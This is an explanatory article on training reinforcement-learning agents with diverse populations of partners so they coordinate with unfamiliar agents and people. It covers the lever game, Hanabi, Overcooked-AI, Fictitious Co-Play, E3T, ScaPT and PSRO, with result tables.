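# Diverse populations of training partners and robustness to unfamiliar agents

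## Why agents trained with copies of themselves fail with strangers

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a scoring rule assigns a reward, and the training algorithm makes well-rewarded actions more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in one environment, so the best action for each depends on what the others do. The easiest way to supply the other agents during training is to use copies of the agent itself, which is called self-play. Self-play has produced superhuman programs for Go and poker, but it prepares agents much less well for cooperation. An agent trained only with its own copies often fails when paired with a person, and often even with an agent from another run of the same training program. A common remedy is to replace the copies with a population, a set of training partners that behave differently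 from one another. How the partners should differ, and how much this helps, are still open questions.

The problem is harder to see in competitive games. In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, point out that any equilibrium strategy for such a game has a worst-case guarantee against any opponent, and a weak opponent can only improve the result. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, use two small game trees to contrast competitive and cooperative games. In the competitive tree, the agent plans for a reward of 3 and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative tree, it plans for 8, but the human makes a similar mistake and both get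 1.

### Self-play and cross-play scores

The basic setting is a game for two players with one shared reward. At each step the environment is in some state, both players choose an action, and the two actions together determine the reward and the odds of each possible next state. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, use this form. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it has observed. The return is the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. For policies a and b, the expected return when they play together is

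J(a, b) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The self-play score of a policy a is J(a, a), and self-play training searches for the policy that maximizes it. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. The two seats may differ (for example, one player may move first), so the usual cross-play score is the average over both seatings, ½[J(a, b) + J(b, a)].

To score a training method, researchers run it several times from different random seeds and pair every resulting agent with itself and with every other. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) arranges the scores in a square table. The mean of the diagonal is the method's self-play score, the mean of the other cells is its cross-play score, and the difference between them is the self-play–cross-play gap. A large gap indicates that agents rely on habits they share only with their training partner. A small gap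 is a good sign only if the scores are decent, since agents that can't play at all do equally badly with everyone. Wolski and colleagues therefore excluded 11 of their 22 implementations for low self-play scores before comparing the rest.

### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard illustration. Two players who cannot talk to each other face the same ten levers, and each pulls one. If both pull the same lever, they receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers have a reward of 1.0 and one has a reward of 0.9. The levers are unlabeled, so the players cannot tell the nine 1.0 levers apart.

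Suppose one self-play run ends with both copies pulling what an observer would call lever 4, which gives them the maximum score of 1.0. Another run is just as likely to end on lever 7 and also score 1.0 with itself. If an agent from one run is paired with an agent from another, the chance that both learned the same lever is 9 × (1/9 × 1/9) = 1/9, so their expected cross-play return is about 0.11. Had both agents learned to pull the odd lever, they would score 0.9 with themselves and with each other. Self-play normally won't settle on that lever, because 0.9 is worse than 1.0 within a single training run. Hu and colleagues trained agents on the game from 30 seeds, and as expected, the agents scored perfectly in training but failed to coordinate at test time.

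"Pull lever 4" and "drive on the left" are conventions, each one of several workable ways to coordinate that succeed only if both partners follow the same one. An otherwise competent agent that relies on a convention it happened to learn in training has overfitted to its partner, like a student who memorises last year's exam paper. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give a more concrete example in which robots swerve to avoid collisions. Each training run settles at random on left or right, so robots from different runs crash half the time. Slowing down would be the equivalent of pulling the 0.9 lever.

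The evidence so far suggests that language models may also have this problem, even though they learn from much the same human text and need no self-play on the game at hand. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested them on a small game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees one of the two animals and Bob has to guess which, for +10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal without losing points by switching a light on or leaving it off, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. Either player can also end the game for a small reward. "Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" both work perfectly if the players share the convention. Without an agreement, the sensible choice is to remove the wall and take a guaranteed 5 points.

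The prompts told the models that they would face independently developed partners, but average scores across different models still fell well below 5. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that the choice of signal was arbitrary and then used the light for "cat" anyway. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, read it as "dog" and called that the natural convention. Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy made the results worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75% of cases to about 5%, even though it had no consistent convention to rely on. Newer models don't reliably do better. More reasoning effort led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removes it far less often than GPT-5.2.

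Some preliminary evidence points the other way. In the card game Hanabi, described below, *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports that teams mixing a stronger and a weaker language model scored between the two models' self-play scores. This result covers only one pair of models, and neither plays especially well (14.9 and 11.3 points out of 25). Weak players may have few private conventions that could conflict, which could explain why the mixed teams did not do worse.

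### Avoiding conventions, or preparing for many of them

Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a partner never met in training, without further training. "Ad hoc teamwork" refers to nearly the same problem. There are two broad approaches to it.

One approach is to train agents to avoid arbitrary conventions. Other-Play, proposed by Hu and colleagues, does this using symmetries, which are relabellings of a game's states, observations and actions that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, any shuffle of the nine 1.0 levers is a symmetry. Self-play maximises J(a, a), while Other-Play maximises the average of J(a, φ(a)), where φ is a randomly drawn symmetry and φ(a) is the same policy acting under the shuffled labels. In practice, each agent gets its own random relabelling at the start of every training episode.

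If the policy pulls the odd lever with probability p, the shuffle leaves that lever alone but spreads the partner's remaining probability, 1 − p, evenly over the other nine. The expected return is 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9. Always avoiding the odd lever (p = 0) gives 0.11, and always pulling it (p = 1) gives 0.9. Settling on lever 4 no longer helps, because the partner's lever 4 is a different lever each time.

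The alternative is to accept that partners will have conventions and to prepare for many of them. The designer assembles a population of partners and trains a cooperator to be a best response to it, meaning the policy with the highest expected return when paired with that population. This doesn't help in the one-shot lever game because, as Treutlein and colleagues observe, a best response to a population of self-play agents picks at random among the 1.0 levers and so still earns 1/9. Hu and colleagues tried population training in Hanabi, got poor cross-play scores, and remarked afterwards that they should have expected this from the lever game. A population becomes useful when the game lasts long enough for the cooperator to notice what its partner is doing and adapt to it, as in a repeated lever game, where early pulls reveal the partner's lever.

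Other-Play and population training differ in what they assume about the stranger. Other-Play assumes that the stranger's designers also used Other-Play. In the lever game, an Other-Play agent paired with an ordinary self-play agent scores exactly zero, which is worse than guessing. Population training makes no such assumption about the stranger's designers, but it needs training partners that resemble the stranger.

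Other-Play has further limits. Someone must supply the symmetries, and *OvercookedV2* (2025) notes that in a cooking game they change with the kitchen's floor plan. Treutlein and colleagues proved that several incompatible policies can tie for the best Other-Play score, in which case separately trained agents may again end up with different ones. A shared tie-breaking rule fixes this, but zero-shot coordination was meant to work without arbitrary rules agreed beforehand. Lucas and Allen (2022) point out in *Any-Play* that some conventions break no symmetry, so shuffling labels does not remove them.

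Two teams that implement the same published method will differ in many small details of code, which could be enough to spoil coordination between their agents. Wolski and colleagues found little sign of this in the one game they tested. When they paired Other-Play agents across 11 implementations, the average score was 4.85, compared with 4.89 for agents that shared an implementation.

### Hanabi

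Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who see everyone's cards except their own. The team tries to build a stack in each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of eight shared tokens on a hint, which points out all of a teammate's cards of one colour or one rank. Discarding a card recovers a token, and three misplays end the game. Hints are too scarce to describe every card that matters, so good teams rely on conventions that give hints extra meaning. Bard and colleagues found one trained agent that used colour hints to mark a teammate's fourth card as safe to discard, while another used them to show which card to play. Their ten best separately trained two-player agents scored 20 or more with copies of themselves, but scores dropped sharply when different agents were paired, for some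 agents to almost nothing.

To measure the gap, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents for each of four variants of the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), at the time the strongest learning method for the game. In the auxiliary task listed in the table, the agent also learns to predict whether each of its own cards is playable.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
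| SAD + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD + auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD + auxiliary task + Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Self-play scores are nearly the same across these methods, while cross-play scores vary almost ninefold, so anyone judging by self-play alone would call the methods equivalent. The theory doesn't quite explain why the auxiliary task, which has nothing to do with strangers, raised cross-play scores more than Other-Play did on its own. Hu and colleagues suggest that the task pushes agents to act on what the hints literally establish about the cards.

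They then recruited 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each of two agents. People averaged 15.75 points with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on 3. The self-play agent did badly with people even though it scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. So a good cross-play score within one method does not guarantee a good score with human partners.

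### Overcooked-AI, and the first measured failure with people

Carroll and colleagues built the other standard test, Overcooked-AI, from the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small grid-shaped kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it for a shared reward of 20. Each cook can move in four directions, stand still or interact with what is in front of it. The five original kitchens pose different problems. For example, Cramped Room makes collisions likely, and Forced Coordination splits the work so that neither cook can serve a soup alone. The conventions are simpler than in Hanabi, such as which pot to use or which way to walk around the counter.

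Their 2019 study examined how agents trained without human data would fare with people. The researchers recorded pairs of people playing together, with between 12 and 17 usable games per kitchen, and split the recordings in two. They then trained a model on each half to imitate human play by behaviour cloning, or predicting the action a person took in each situation. One model served as a training partner, and the other, the human proxy, was used only at test time, to stand in for people. They compared agents trained by self-play, by population-based training, and with the first model as a partner.

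Self-play and population-trained agents performed excellently when paired with themselves. When paired with the human proxy, they struggled to match an agent trained only to imitate people. An agent trained with this imitator as its partner did much better with the proxy, and came closer to the performance of a reference agent that had trained with the proxy itself.

Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, each person playing with one type of agent. The agent trained on human data scored higher than the self-play and population-based agents in three kitchens, and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Across all five kitchens, its advantage was statistically significant over both self-play (p = .01) and population-based training (p < .01). The effect was weaker than with the proxy, probably because people adapt. They worked out which route an inflexible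 agent would keep taking and got out of its way, which the proxy could not do.

Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games in which participants did nothing, the recording was cut short, or people seemed to be testing the agent rather than cooking. With those games included, the advantage over self-play falls just short of significance (p = .06). They also considered whether the imitation helped only because its erratic play exposed the agent to more varied situations, and not because it resembled people. They thought this unlikely, partly because population-based training had failed too. But their population had three members with the same network architecture, and at each round a modified copy of the best member replaced the worst. Because nothing in that procedure keeps the members different, the study doesn't show how a varied population would do, a question taken up in later work on Fictitious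 Co-Play and other population methods.

### Robust on average, robust in the worst case

Robustness means keeping a high return with unfamiliar partners. Average robustness is the mean of J(a, b) over partners b drawn from some distribution, and worst-case robustness is the lowest J(a, b) over some set of partners. If nine self-play agents have each settled on a different 1.0 lever, an agent that always pulls lever 4 averages 1/9 with them and has a worst case of 0. An agent that picks among the nine levers at random has the same average, but its worst case is also 1/9.

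In a cooperative game, an agent's worst-case score is meaningful only over a restricted set of partners, because a partner trying to fail can ruin almost any agent's score. Chaudhary and colleagues describe the same problem in training, where a simulated partner rewarded only for lowering the team's score learns to sabotage the task and so no longer resembles anyone an agent should prepare for.

Both measures depend on who the test partners are, and researchers generally use three kinds. Separately trained agents are the easiest to obtain. Most studies train them with the same method as the agent being tested, which Lucas and Allen consider too easy a test. They found that Other-Play and other methods that scored well in cross-play within one algorithm did worse in cross-play between algorithms. More recently, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports large drops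 for most existing methods when their agents met partners from other methods in a navigation task. Lucas and Allen acknowledge that scores between algorithms depend on which algorithms the tester puts in the pool, and that a pool can favour one family of methods.

Models that imitate people, called proxies, are the next step up. They now exist for Hanabi as well as for cooking. *The Convention Gap* (2026) describes Hanabi proxies built from games on the public site hanab.live. Proxies are repeatable and don't tire, but they can be poor copies. In two of the five kitchens in Carroll and colleagues' study, they played clearly worse than the average person.

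Most of this work ultimately aims to produce agents that cooperate well with people, who are also the most expensive partners to test with. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) uses all three kinds of partner and adds a questionnaire about how the cooperation felt to the human players, which scores alone don't show. Lucas and Allen cite a Hanabi experiment in which people strongly disliked playing with an agent that had excellent cross-play scores, and preferred a teammate that had not been optimised for cross-play.

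## What population-based training means

Researchers use "population-based training" to mean several different procedures. In Carroll and colleagues' study, three learners trained together while the best replaced the worst. The name originally referred to a way of tuning a learner's settings, in which the members of the population never need to interact. In population play, the members train with one another. Most later work on cooperation instead trains a set of partners, freezes them, and then trains a cooperator with them. These procedures differ in how well they keep a population varied, so a good or bad result for one is weak evidence about the others.

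### Copying the better learners

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues introduced the name in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). They wanted a better way to choose hyperparameters, the settings that a training algorithm does not learn, such as the size of each update to the network. Good values are hard to guess, and the best value often changes during training.

Population-based training starts many learners in parallel, each with its own hyperparameters and random starting weights (the numbers in the network that training adjusts). At intervals, the algorithm ranks the learners by recent score. In one common version, it replaces the weights and hyperparameters of each learner in the bottom 20% with those of a random learner in the top 20%. It then multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 1.2 or 0.8, and training continues. At the end, the researcher keeps the best learner.

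This works well for tuning. On 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D tasks, 40 learners with copying reached 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for 40 learners without it. But each of these agents played alone, so the result isn't evidence about how well agents play with partners.

Copying also reduces variety. Suppose five learners, A to E, start from different random weights. If E receives a copy of A's weights, E's line ends, and because the procedure never starts a new line, the number of surviving lines can only fall. Jaderberg and colleagues traced the ancestry of their agents in two experiments and found that every final agent descended from the same initial one, although several lines had survived for a long time. This hardly matters if the aim is one good learner, but in a partner population, any convention that only E had learned disappears with its line. Copies can diverge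 as they train, but they start with the same behavior.

Jaderberg and colleagues found that population-based training gave erratic and sometimes worse results with populations of ten or fewer, and that 20 to 40 members were enough for consistent gains.

### Population play

In population play, the program draws two members of the population at random for each episode, and both learn from the game. In a competitive game, this can help keep members different, because a member can gain by exploiting a habit that many opponents share. League training in StarCraft builds on the same idea. When the players share a reward, training instead pushes members towards shared habits.

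The lever game shows why. Suppose six agents in a population of ten pull lever 4 and four pull lever 7. An agent that pulls lever 7 matches 3 of the 9 others, so it earns 0.33 on average. If it switched to lever 4, it would match 6 of the 9 and earn 0.67. Learning therefore moves the minority towards the majority's lever, and each switch increases the incentive for the rest to switch. Once all ten agents pull lever 4, training with the population is no different from self-play.

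In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) say this pull towards playing the same way is why population play produces agents not very different from self-play agents. In longer games, the members could in principle learn to adapt to each other's conventions, but agreeing on one is usually easier.

Both copying and this pull towards agreement affected Carroll and colleagues' agents. The results showed in Coordination Ring, a kitchen where two cooks block each other unless they go round in the same direction. For each part of the task, an agent usually expected movement in one direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise. People had no fixed preference, so the agent often collided with them and kept pushing until they gave way.

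Strouse and colleagues suspect that diversity collapsed in that study because a population of three was too small. Their own population play, with 32 members and no copying, scored significantly better than self-play. So a large population whose members train together seems to help somewhat, even though nothing keeps them different.

### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse and colleagues proposed a method, Fictitious Co-Play, that avoids the pull towards agreement by never letting the partners meet. It has two stages.

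The first stage trains N partners by self-play, each in a separate run with a different random seed. During each run the program saves checkpoints, which are copies of the agent as it was at that moment. The main experiments used 32 partners and kept three checkpoints of each:

- the untrained agent, which acts more or less at random
- the agent from the middle of training, when its score was closest to half its final score
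- the fully trained agent

In the second stage the resulting 96 partners are frozen, meaning that they no longer learn. The program draws one at random for each episode and trains the cooperator, c, to maximise its average return with all of them:

(1/96) Σᵢ Σₖ J(c, pᵢₖ)

Here pᵢₖ is checkpoint k of the partner from seed i. The partners are frozen, so the cooperator has to do all the adapting. Its network has a memory, which lets it use the early part of an episode to infer what kind of partner it has.

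Separate seeds can lead to different conventions, such as clockwise or anticlockwise movement in Coordination Ring, while checkpoints from a single run differ mainly in skill. An untrained partner does little except get in the way, and a half-trained one delivers some soups but wastes a lot of time. A person new to the game probably has more in common with these partners than with an expert. Checkpoints also require no extra training, since the run passes through those stages anyway.

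To find out how much each kind of variety mattered, Strouse and colleagues trained versions of the cooperator without the two earlier checkpoints, with partners of varied network architecture, or with both changes. They tested each version in their own version of Overcooked-AI, pairing it with a human proxy, a mixed group of 60 held-out self-play agents, and untrained agents. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per episode.

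| Test partner | Fictitious Co-Play | Without earlier checkpoints | With varied architectures | Varied architectures, no earlier checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Held-out self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Removing the earlier checkpoints cut the cooperator's score with the human proxy by more than half. Varying the architecture recovered part of that loss but did not improve the score when the checkpoints were included.

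They also varied the number of seeds while keeping all three checkpoints. With the human proxy, deliveries rose from 8.4 with 4 seeds to 10.2 with 16 and 10.6 with 32, then levelled off (10.8 with 128). Four seeds with three checkpoints each make only 12 partners, yet they produced a much better cooperator than the 32 fully trained partners in the ablation did (8.4 deliveries against 4.7). In these kitchens, then, variety in skill helped far more than additional conventions. This may not hold in a game like Hanabi, which has many more conventions to learn.

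Two of the three groups of test partners give Fictitious Co-Play an advantage. The held-out self-play agents and the untrained agents came from the same process as the partners it trained with, and Strouse and colleagues say that good results with untrained partners are not surprising. The human proxy is a fairer test. When paired with the proxy, Fictitious Co-Play did better than self-play and population play, and also better than an agent trained with a similar imitation of human play.

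### Scores and preferences with people

The researchers then recruited 114 people online. After a tutorial, each played 20 one-minute games, four in each of the five kitchens, and earned 10 cents for every dish served. Their partners came from all the training methods, in random order. After every two games, participants rated on a five-point scale which of the last two partners they preferred. In the 2019 study, participants could not make this comparison because each played with only one type of agent.

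People paired with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than people paired with any other agent (p < .001 in each case), including the version of Fictitious Co-Play trained without earlier checkpoints. In every kitchen, Fictitious Co-Play did at least about as well as self-play, population play and the imitation-trained agent.

People also preferred it, though less clearly. The preference was clear over self-play (p < .001), less clear over population play (p = .011), and only just significant over the imitation-trained agent (p = .047). People delivered about as many soups with the population-play agent as with the imitation-trained one, but liked the imitation-trained one better (p = .003).

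Records of the games offer some clues to why the method worked. In kitchens with two pots, people and the Fictitious Co-Play agent used both about equally, while the other agents strongly favoured one. People also stood still much of the time. Fully trained self-play partners rarely do that, but some of the weaker checkpoints do, which may be partly why the checkpoints helped so much.

These results weakened the case that an agent needs human data to cooperate well with people, at least in this game. They don't show that human data is useless, because the rival agent trained with a single imitation model, while the Fictitious Co-Play agent had 96 partners. The imitation model was also trained on less data than the one in the 2019 study (12,000 steps per kitchen, compared with 18,000). Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches so that partners are both varied and human-like.

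### The cost of a population

Fictitious Co-Play with 32 seeds takes 33 training runs, one for each partner and one for the cooperator. Each run lasted a billion steps and took three to eight days on one graphics processor, depending on the size of the training population. The partners can train in parallel, and the same set can be reused to train other cooperators. But Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large population to cover enough strategies.

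Methods that train partners to behave differently from one another can take even more computing time per partner. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) introduced one such method, MEP, which rewards a population for varied action choices and then trains a cooperator with that population. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2023) report in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* that training one MEP agent for a single kitchen can take over 15 hours on one graphics processor, compared with under 1 hour for self-play.

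Their alternative, E3T, has no population and only one training stage. The agent trains with a noisy copy of itself:

partner = ε × (random policy) + (1 − ε) × (copy of the agent)

At each step, the partner picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise acts as the agent would. E3T also adds a network that predicts the partner's next action from the partner's last five actions and the situations in which it took them. The agent uses this prediction when choosing its own action.

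Yan and colleagues compared the methods on training time in Cramped Room and on average reward with human proxies across the five kitchens.

| Method | Training time (hours) | Average reward with human proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.5 | 65.8 |
| Population-based training with copying | 2.7 | 66.8 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 7.6 | 71.7 |
| MEP | 17.9 | 89.7 |
| E3T | 1.9 | 114.1 |

E3T scored highest and took about a tenth of MEP's training time. It also did better than MEP in a test with 20 people. The human results for the other methods came from earlier studies, so only the comparison with MEP is direct.

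Fictitious Co-Play does much worse here than its original results suggest, and its lead over self-play is within the margin of error. The two studies used different versions of the game, different learning algorithms and different views of the kitchen, any of which could have affected the results. A method's rank as a baseline in someone else's experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well it can perform.

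Noise cannot replace a population because it does not supply new conventions. In the lever game with ε = 0.5, a noisy copy of an agent that pulls lever 4 still pulls lever 4 with probability 0.55, because its random choices sometimes land on that lever too. The agent therefore earns 0.55 on average. Settling on the 0.9 lever would earn 0.9 × 0.55, or about 0.50, so training still favours an arbitrary 1.0 lever, as in self-play.

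Noise puts the agent in situations that a competent copy would never create, much as the weaker checkpoints do in Fictitious Co-Play. It may also discourage conventions that fail as soon as a partner makes a mistake. Yan and colleagues tried the noisy partner without the prediction network in a simulated football game with three attackers. Teams assembled from separate self-play runs scored in 7% of attempts on average, and teams trained with noise scored in 49%, though these figures are rough because each method had only three runs. Carroll and colleagues had doubted that erratic partners alone could explain the benefit of training with imitated humans, but these results make that explanation more plausible.

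The right amount of noise depends on the task. Yan and colleagues set the noise level, ε, to 0.5 in four kitchens but to 0 in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can finish a soup alone, so an agent has little chance to learn with a partner that acts at random. Because the partner has no added noise in that kitchen, E3T's advantage over self-play there must come from predicting the partner.

### Larger populations through shared parameters

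*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (Hui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) keeps a population of partners but reduces the resources each one needs. Its method, Scalable Population Training (ScaPT), builds all the partners into one network. The partners share most of the network, including the part that processes observations and stores information about past play. Each has only a small output module of its own, so adding a partner means adding a module instead of a whole network. Unlike the partners in Fictitious Co-Play, these keep learning while the cooperator trains.

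Partners that share most of a network easily end up behaving alike, so ScaPT adds a term to the training objective that pushes them apart. The term is based on mutual information, which here measures how much it helps, when predicting an action, to know which partner is acting. For an action a taken by partner u after observations h, the quantity to average is

log [ p(a | u, h) / p(a | h) ]

where p(a | h) is the probability of the action averaged over all the partners. If they all behave alike, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. In practice, the algorithm uses a simpler substitute that lowers the value every other partner assigns to the action one partner has just taken. When Hui and colleagues switched the term off, the partners soon chose the same action almost every time. Training scores stayed high, but cross-play scores fell.

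ScaPT saves a lot of memory. On a server with 128 GB of main memory and 48 GB of graphics memory, MEP could fit a population of only one in five-player Hanabi, because each partner needed its own store of past games. It scored 6.69 with partners from other training methods, while ScaPT, with a population of eight, scored 11.39. A population of one has no diversity, so this comparison mostly measures how much fits in memory. When Hui and colleagues rebuilt MEP on their shared network and gave both methods five partners in two-player Hanabi, MEP scored 15.64 and ScaPT 15.95. Most of the benefit seems to come from sharing the network, and little from ScaPT's diversity term.

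They then varied the population size in five-player Hanabi, with both methods on the shared network. The table gives scores out of 25.

| Population size | ScaPT with separately trained ScaPT agents | ScaPT with agents from other methods | MEP with agents from other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.88 | 6.18 | 7.08 |
| 5 | 11.07 | 11.35 | 8.84 |
| 8 | 10.61 | 11.39 | 10.48 |
| 15 | 8.40 | 9.10 | 8.25 |

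Increasing the number of training partners from two to five helped a lot. Increasing it to eight still improved MEP but barely helped ScaPT, and both did worse with 15. Each score comes from only four training runs, so the small differences mean little, but a third method that Hui and colleagues tested also declined at 15.

They do not explain the decline. One possible cause is that every run had the same length, so each partner in a larger population received a smaller share of the training. In Fictitious Co-Play, each partner gets its own full training run, and Strouse and colleagues saw scores level off but not fall, even with 128 seeds. If the smaller share of training caused the decline, sharing a network saves memory, but each partner still needs enough training.

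## Diverse opponents in competitive games

An agent trained to cooperate needs varied partners because unfamiliar ones may follow conventions it has never seen. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent, but training may never reach an equilibrium without varied opponents.

Repeatedly training an agent to beat its latest version can fail when strategies beat one another in a cycle. In a transitive game, strategies have a fixed order of strength, so A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. The agent then makes steady progress. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that plays Rock learns Paper, then Scissors, then Rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but the agent does not improve overall.

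Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, note that the payoffs of any game split into a transitive part and a non-transitive part, in which wins against some strategies come with losses to others. Many real games have a lot of both. An agent can handle the transitive part by getting stronger, but for the non-transitive part it needs to train against a set of opponents that includes those who counter its habits.

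### Exploitability

The usual measure of progress in these games is exploitability. Let u(a, b) be the average payoff to a player who uses strategy a against an opponent who uses b. If the two seats are interchangeable, the exploitability of a strategy s is

max over all b of u(b, s)

which is what the best possible opponent wins from s on average. If one seat has an advantage, the definition subtracts the value of the game, meaning what that opponent would win anyway at equilibrium. Always playing Rock has an exploitability of 1, because Paper wins every round. Picking each move with probability 1/3 has an exploitability of 0, and it is the game's only equilibrium.

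This measures worst-case robustness over all opponents, whereas a cooperative game requires restricting the set of partners. In a zero-sum game, an opponent can hurt the agent only by winning, so every loss points to a real weakness. Some papers add the two players' figures and others average them, so the numbers below are comparable only within a study.

### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the method on which most later work builds, policy-space response oracles (PSRO). An "oracle" here is a training procedure that returns a best response. The method works as follows:

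1. Give each player a population with one policy, which may simply act at random.
2. Play every policy against every opposing policy and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game in which a "move" is the choice of a policy, and compute a mixture for each player, such as the equilibrium of the small game.
4. Train a new policy for each player by reinforcement learning, as an approximate best response to the opponent's mixture. The opponents stay frozen during this step.
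5. Add the new policies to the populations, fill in the missing payoffs, and go back to step 3. Stop when no new policy beats the current mixture.

Several older methods correspond to particular choices of the rule in step 3. Putting all the weight on the opponent's latest policy gives the circular training described above. Equal weights give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give double oracle, an older method for small games. Lanctot and colleagues were wary of using the equilibrium alone, because training a best response to it gives no experience of situations that equilibrium play never reaches. Their own rules give every policy at least a minimum probability for this reason.

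In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players start with only Rock and step 3 uses the equilibrium. The only possible mixture is Rock, so training finds Paper. In the game between Rock and Paper, Paper never loses, so the equilibrium puts all its weight on Paper, and training finds Scissors. With all three in the table, the equilibrium gives each a weight of one third, and the procedure stops because no strategy beats that mixture.

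After the second step, the population contains Rock and Paper, but the chosen mixture is pure Paper. Its exploitability is still 1 because it loses every round to Scissors. A better mixture of one third Rock and two thirds Paper loses only 1/3 per round on average against either Paper or Scissors. The equilibrium of the small game is pure Paper because Scissors is not in the table yet.

Studies score a population either by the exploitability of the mixture that the algorithm chose or by the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the population could achieve, which is known as population exploitability. For a population of Rock and Paper, the first score is 1 and the second is 1/3. Several disagreements in this literature arise because some studies report the first score and others report the second.

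Lanctot and colleagues tested their method on laser tag, in which two agents in a small maze score a point for tagging each other. The game isn't strictly zero-sum, because a tagged agent loses no points. They used a faster version of the method that trains a fixed number of successive policies in parallel. Agents that had simply learned side by side lost 34% of their reward on the smallest map when they met an agent from another run, and 72% on the largest. With response-oracle training, the losses were 6% and 15%. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar players therefore also occurs in competitive games, and training against a mixture of opponents can shrink it a lot.

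In Leduc poker, a game with six cards, Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO with a version of fictitious play that uses neural networks. PSRO's exploitability fell faster at first but levelled off at a higher value. However, its policies won more against a set of fixed opponents. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that PSRO trades some precision in finding the equilibrium for some ability to adapt to different opponents. Even in a zero-sum game, one method can therefore be less robust than another in the worst case but more robust on average.

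### A bonus for diverse payoffs

Best responses can be slow to fill a population with useful counters, since new policies often resemble old ones. Many later versions of PSRO therefore change step 4, so that training maximises

payoff against the opponent's mixture + λ × diversity

where λ sets the weight of the bonus. They differ mainly in what counts as diversity. Perez Nieves and colleagues measure it from the payoff table M, in which each row lists one policy's payoffs against all the opponents:

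D = Tr(I − (MMᵀ + I)⁻¹)

Here I is the identity matrix, Mᵀ is M with rows and columns swapped, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The formula comes from a way of drawing random subsets that makes similar items unlikely to appear together. D, called the expected cardinality, is the expected size of such a subset. It is usually larger when the policies in a population do well against different opponents than when they are near-duplicates.

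For Rock alone, M is 0, so D = 0. For Rock and Paper, the rows of M are (0, −1) and (1, 0), so MMᵀ is the identity matrix I. Adding I and inverting gives ½I. Subtracting that from I leaves ½I, and D is its trace, ½ + ½ = 1. For all three moves, MMᵀ has the eigenvalues 3, 3 and 0. Each eigenvalue x contributes x/(1 + x) to D, so D = ¾ + ¾ + 0 = 1.5.

| Population | Chosen mixture | Exploitability of the chosen mixture | Population exploitability | Expected cardinality |
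|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rock, Paper | Paper | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Rock, Paper, Scissors | ⅓ each | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

At the second step, diversity rises from 0 to 1 while the chosen mixture stays just as easy to beat. The population improved, but the algorithm did not use the improvement.

The score can also rise when the population gains no new strategy. Adding a second copy of Paper to Rock and Paper raises D from 1 to 1.33, because the copy adds another row and column of payoffs. This is partly a side effect of how Perez Nieves and colleagues designed the measure. They wanted it to work even when a population contains duplicates, a case in which simpler measures based on volume drop to zero.

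They also discuss a game with a fourth strategy that beats Rock, Paper and Scissors, winning 0.4 against each. The fourth strategy alone is an equilibrium, with an exploitability of 0 and a diversity of 0. A population of the other three has a diversity of 1.5 but loses 0.4 to the fourth. Diversity helps only to the extent that a game is non-transitive, and in this game a single strong strategy makes it unnecessary.

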